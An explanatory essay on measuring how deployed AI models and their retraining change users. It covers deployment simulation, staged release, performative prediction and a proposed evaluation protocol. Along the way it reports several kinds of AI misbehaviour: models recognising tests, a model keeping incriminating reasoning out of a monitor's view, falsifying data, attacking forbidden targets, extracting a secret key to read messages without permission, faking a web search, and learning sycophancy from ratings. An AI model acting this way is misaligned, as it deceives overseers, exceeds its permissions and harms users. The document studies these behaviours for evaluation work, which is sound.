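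Challenging prompts are much less useful for forecasting what a model will do after release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) compared OpenAI's challenging prompts with real use of several GPT-5 models. For faults whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between one model and the next, the prompts predicted the direction of the change in 7 of 13 cases, about as well as chance, while deployment simulation predicted it in 12.

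Part of this failure may come from how developers choose the prompts. Suppose two models each mishandle 1 percent of requests, but not the same ones. On a test of the older model's failures, the older model scores 0 percent and the newer one close to 100, although neither is safer. OpenAI warns that error rates on these prompts do not represent ordinary use, but comparing models on them can also mislead.

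Prompts also go out of date. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tried the same method on a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The resulting forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, against 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. (The older collection also came from different users, so age may not account for the whole gap.)

Language models can also recognise tests. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it identified at least 98.9 percent of those from conventional tests as tests, but only about 5 percent of those from real conversations or simulated deployments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, expects evaluations to grow more misleading over time, and argues that if a developer's scores only hold steady, its models' alignment is getting worse. This is conjecture, though OpenAI found more signs of test recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra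 than in GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI constructs some tests after a model has finished training, so the model can't learn them during training, but it can still recognise them as tests.

### Testing the whole deployment

A developer can instead treat a release as an experiment by giving the new version to a random share of users, keeping a holdout group on the old one, and widening the release in steps. The experiment measures the combined effect of the model and people's responses to it, so it captures steering.

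Results from deployment simulation suggest how far off a forecast can be without such an experiment. For GPT-5.4, its forecasts were more accurate than assuming no change for only 11 of 20 faults. The worst forecast was for a fault in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2.

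Most of the largest errors came from fixable differences between the simulation's software and ChatGPT's. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This modest error suggests that changes in what people asked mattered less than one might fear, at least between these two models.

However, behaviour also shifted after release. The rate of a typical fault varied more during one model's deployment than between successive models. OpenAI was changing the models' standing instructions during these periods, so users' adaptation can't explain all of the variation. A randomised comparison group would show how much of the variation came from users.

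The main objection to relying on staged release is that some harms are too severe to discover this way. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, which a simulation of 1 million would probably miss. A small first stage would probably miss it too, and a large one might reveal it only after the catastrophe had happened. Staged release therefore has to come after tests of extreme situations and cannot replace them.

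### Removing the incentive to influence people

Some researchers would rather train models that gain nothing by influencing people. *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rorke, 2017) describes a counterfactual oracle, a question-answering system that earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. A random process occasionally hides an answer, and the developers then wait for the outcome and reward the system for accuracy. When people do read an answer, the outcome doesn't affect the reward, so the system gains nothing by manipulating them.

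An overdose score of this kind would learn only from patients whose doctors had not seen their scores, much like a score fitted to a holdout group. This approach suits forecasts but not conversation, because if a chatbot's advice about a marriage stays hidden, there is no reaction to rate and no result to measure.

In *Incentivizing Honest Performative Predictions with Proper Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) studied forecasts that people do read. A proper scoring rule is a formula for scoring forecasts under which forecasters normally do best by reporting what they believe. The researchers showed that this is generally no longer true when the forecast affects the outcome. For example, in the 4 percent example with feedback of +0.5, the honest forecast is 8 percent, but a forecast of 0 has a lower expected squared loss.

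Oesterheld and colleagues found that when an event has two possible outcomes and the forecast has limited influence on which one occurs, scoring rules can make the highest-scoring forecast as close to an honest one as desired. They also proved that this is impossible in general with more than two outcomes, so the result doesn't cover most of what a language model predicts.

An honest forecast can also do harm, since the honest forecast of 8 percent leads to twice as many overdoses as the forecast of 0. And people often want a prediction or an assistant to influence them. Fybish and Susnjak report the philosopher Khosrowi's objection that counteracting a prediction's effects may give up their benefits. Removing a chatbot's incentive to affect its users would also remove its incentive to help them stop smoking.

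### Choosing the model with the best effects

A developer could accept that models influence people and look for the model with the lowest performative risk. If the loss includes harm, this is close to what a health system or a chatbot's users want, and it avoids settling on a model that is stable but harmful.

The objection is that developers usually measure loss by prediction errors or poor ratings, and a model can reduce both by making people easier to predict or to please. When feedback was +0.9, predicting an overdose for every patient gave a loss of only 0.06. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's formula splits this loss into two parts. With a model that predicts 0 for everyone as the baseline, the new model's loss on the baseline's data is 0.96, because 96 percent of those patients did not overdose. Steering then subtracts 0.90 by causing overdoses in most of them.

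Developers can catch such a model by reporting the two parts separately. But steering can also reduce the loss by helping patients, because patients who all receive effective treatment are easy to predict too. Developers can therefore use the split to tell that a model has changed people, but not whether those people are better off.

Performative power measures how much a company could change people in this way. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner defined it in 2022 as the largest average change in people's data that a company could cause by switching to another model available to it. Suppose a chatbot company could make 5 percent of its users completely dependent on its advice without affecting the rest. Its performative power over dependence would be at least 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Because this is an average, a low value can hide severe effects on a few people.

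*An Engine Not a Camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) measured performative power over web traffic. Volunteers installed a browser extension that randomly rearranged their search results to imitate changes to the search engine's algorithm. The researchers compared tens of thousands of clicks across arrangements to estimate how much the order of the results, rather than their quality, determined which ones people clicked. The top result lost a substantial share of its clicks when the extension moved it down.

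Two pages can swap places after a tiny change in their scores, so a small update to a model can redirect many people at once. Farina and Perdomo cite the experiment as evidence that the older theorems do not describe many real systems, because those theorems require small changes in a model to have small effects.

The experiment didn't need the search company's cooperation, and outside researchers could study a chatbot in a similar way. They would test only some of the changes a company could make, so their result would be a lower limit on the company's power. A developer shouldn't simply minimise performative power, because that would also penalise useful advice, but a high value is a reason to measure more carefully what happens to users.

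### A proposed protocol

None of these approaches is enough alone, but parts of them can be combined. The protocol below is a proposal, not an established method. Each step is meant to address a problem in the medical evidence.

1. Name the action that the model's output triggers, and who takes it. In the STORM trial, the same model led to different prescribing once the VHA changed which patients needed a case review.
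2. Choose an outcome whose recording the model cannot affect. Reviews could raise the number of recorded overdoses while preventing real ones, whereas the VHA learned of deaths wherever they occurred.
3. Keep a random holdout group. Researchers who studied opioid tapering without one could not fully separate the harm of a taper from the danger patients were already in.
4. Follow the people who leave. A dismissed patient can disappear from the data along with any overdose that the dismissal caused.
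5. Report results separately for each action, and assign the actions at random where possible. A score can cause 25 overdoses and prevent 25 others without changing the total.
6. Simulate several rounds of retraining. In simulated intensive care, false alarms increased with each update while the AUC hardly moved.
7. Decide in advance which results will halt retraining. Practice Fusion's pain alert was still affecting prescriptions two years after its removal, so stopping late may not undo the harm.

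### A chat assistant retrained on ratings

Suppose a company retrains its assistant every month on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and wants to know how this affects people who ask for personal advice. After each answer, the user may act on the advice, and the company turns the user's rating into a reward. The company can randomly choose which users' assistants learn from ratings, although it can't assign people to act on advice such as leaving a marriage.

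An evaluation could divide users among three versions of a model. The first learns from its own users' ratings, the second receives the same updates without the ratings, and the third changes only for urgent safety fixes. Comparing the first two isolates the effect of the ratings. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update did not include this comparison.

The ratings cannot also serve as the measure of success. Independent researchers could contact a random sample from each group after three months, including people who no longer use the assistant, and ask what they did and how it turned out. Because some people will repeat the assistant's flattering view of their choices, reviewers should also judge the advice without knowing which version wrote it.

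Invented results for 1,000 users of each version show why the people who leave matter:

| After three months | Learns from ratings | Same updates, no ratings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Still using the assistant | 800 | 900 |
| Satisfied, among those still using it | 640 (80%) | 630 (70%) |
| Better off, among all 1,000 | 600 | 650 |

A company that surveyed only its current users would keep the version trained on ratings, although it helped 50 fewer people.

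Averages can also hide harm to a small group, as in the simulated therapy chats, where only 2 percent of users received harmful encouragement. Suppose training on ratings raises the share of people who receive dangerous advice from 5 to 25 percent in a group of that size and changes nothing for anyone else. The overall share rises only from 5 to 5.4 percent. For an 80 percent chance of detecting that increase, the company would need about 48,000 users for each version. If analysts could identify the vulnerable users from information recorded before the experiment, they would need only about 50 of them for each version, which means recruiting about 2,500 users for each. The analysts should choose the groups in advance, because if they search through hundreds, some will by chance appear to be harmed.

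Researchers could then use deployment simulation to test whether the assistant has changed its users. They would take the opening messages that people in each group sent in the third month and have a single frozen model answer all of them. If that model gives dangerous advice more often in reply to the ratings group, the difference must come from the messages, either because those users now ask for different things or because the people who asked for other things have left. The follow-up survey can help separate these two explanations.

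Before the first real update, the company could run six monthly updates with simulated users and record its predictions. If the first real month goes much worse than the simulated one, the company should not trust the simulation for the remaining five.

The company might commit to removing the ratings if the share of people who are better off falls 2 percentage points below the share for the version without ratings. It might also remove them if satisfaction rises while the share who are better off falls for two months in a row, or if it can't reach enough of the people who left. Setting these limits before anyone has seen the results matters more than their exact values. OpenAI had no sycophancy test that could block the GPT-4o update, but it now requires Astra-class models to pass certain alignment tests before staff can use them. After removing the ratings, the company should keep following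 its users, since habits they formed with the old version may last.

### How language models differ from overdose scores

Measurement problems such as faulty recording carry over from medicine because they arise from people and records, not from the inner workings of a model. OpenAI's monitor looks for misbehaviour partly by reading a model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. If both models misbehaved equally often but the monitor caught 90 percent of Sol's cases and 45 percent of Astra's, Astra would receive half as many flags, which is close to the result of the replay of coding tasks. Missed cases are unlikely to explain the whole difference, because Astra also did better in tests that counted actions. In one, Sol attacked a forbidden target in 55.4 percent of attempts and Astra never did.

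An overdose score is the same for a given record in a trial and in a clinic, but a language model may behave differently if it suspects a test. OpenAI reports that this has already affected the results of alignment evaluations. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in only 17 of 10,000 runs of one task. But at its highest reasoning setting, Astra mentioned in about half of Apollo's samples that it might be in a test. Apollo therefore considers the low rates of misbehaviour weak evidence about the model's alignment.

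A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also make it seem more dangerous than it is. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which internet access appeared to be on by accident. Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in some runs, and often considered that the setting might be simulated. If it attacks only when it correctly believes that the targets are fake, the test overstates the danger. Randomised trials with real users reduce the problem because the conversations don't have to imitate real use.

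A doctor can ignore a risk score, but an AI agent's actions take effect immediately. In one replayed task, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it extracted a secret key from a running service and used the key to read messages without asking permission. In real use, one such action could do irreversible damage, and comparing averages between two groups would come too late to prevent it. Developers of agents therefore need fixed tests and live monitoring more than developers of risk scores do.

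Holdout groups are also harder to isolate. A chatbot's text can reach people who never use it and enter the training data of other companies' models. The opioid evidence shows a milder version of this problem, in which fewer prescriptions raised the street price of pills for people who had never been patients. A trial that randomises users will miss effects that reach the treatment and holdout groups equally.

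In other respects, language models are easier to study. STORM's trial needed almost the whole VHA to reach 44,042 patients, whereas a large chatbot company could recruit that many people in minutes. Language models' replies, unlike overdose scores, are also usually partly random, so two people who ask the same question can receive different advice. A company that logs its model versions, settings and replies already has many small experiments, but it still has to find out what happened to the people who received the advice.
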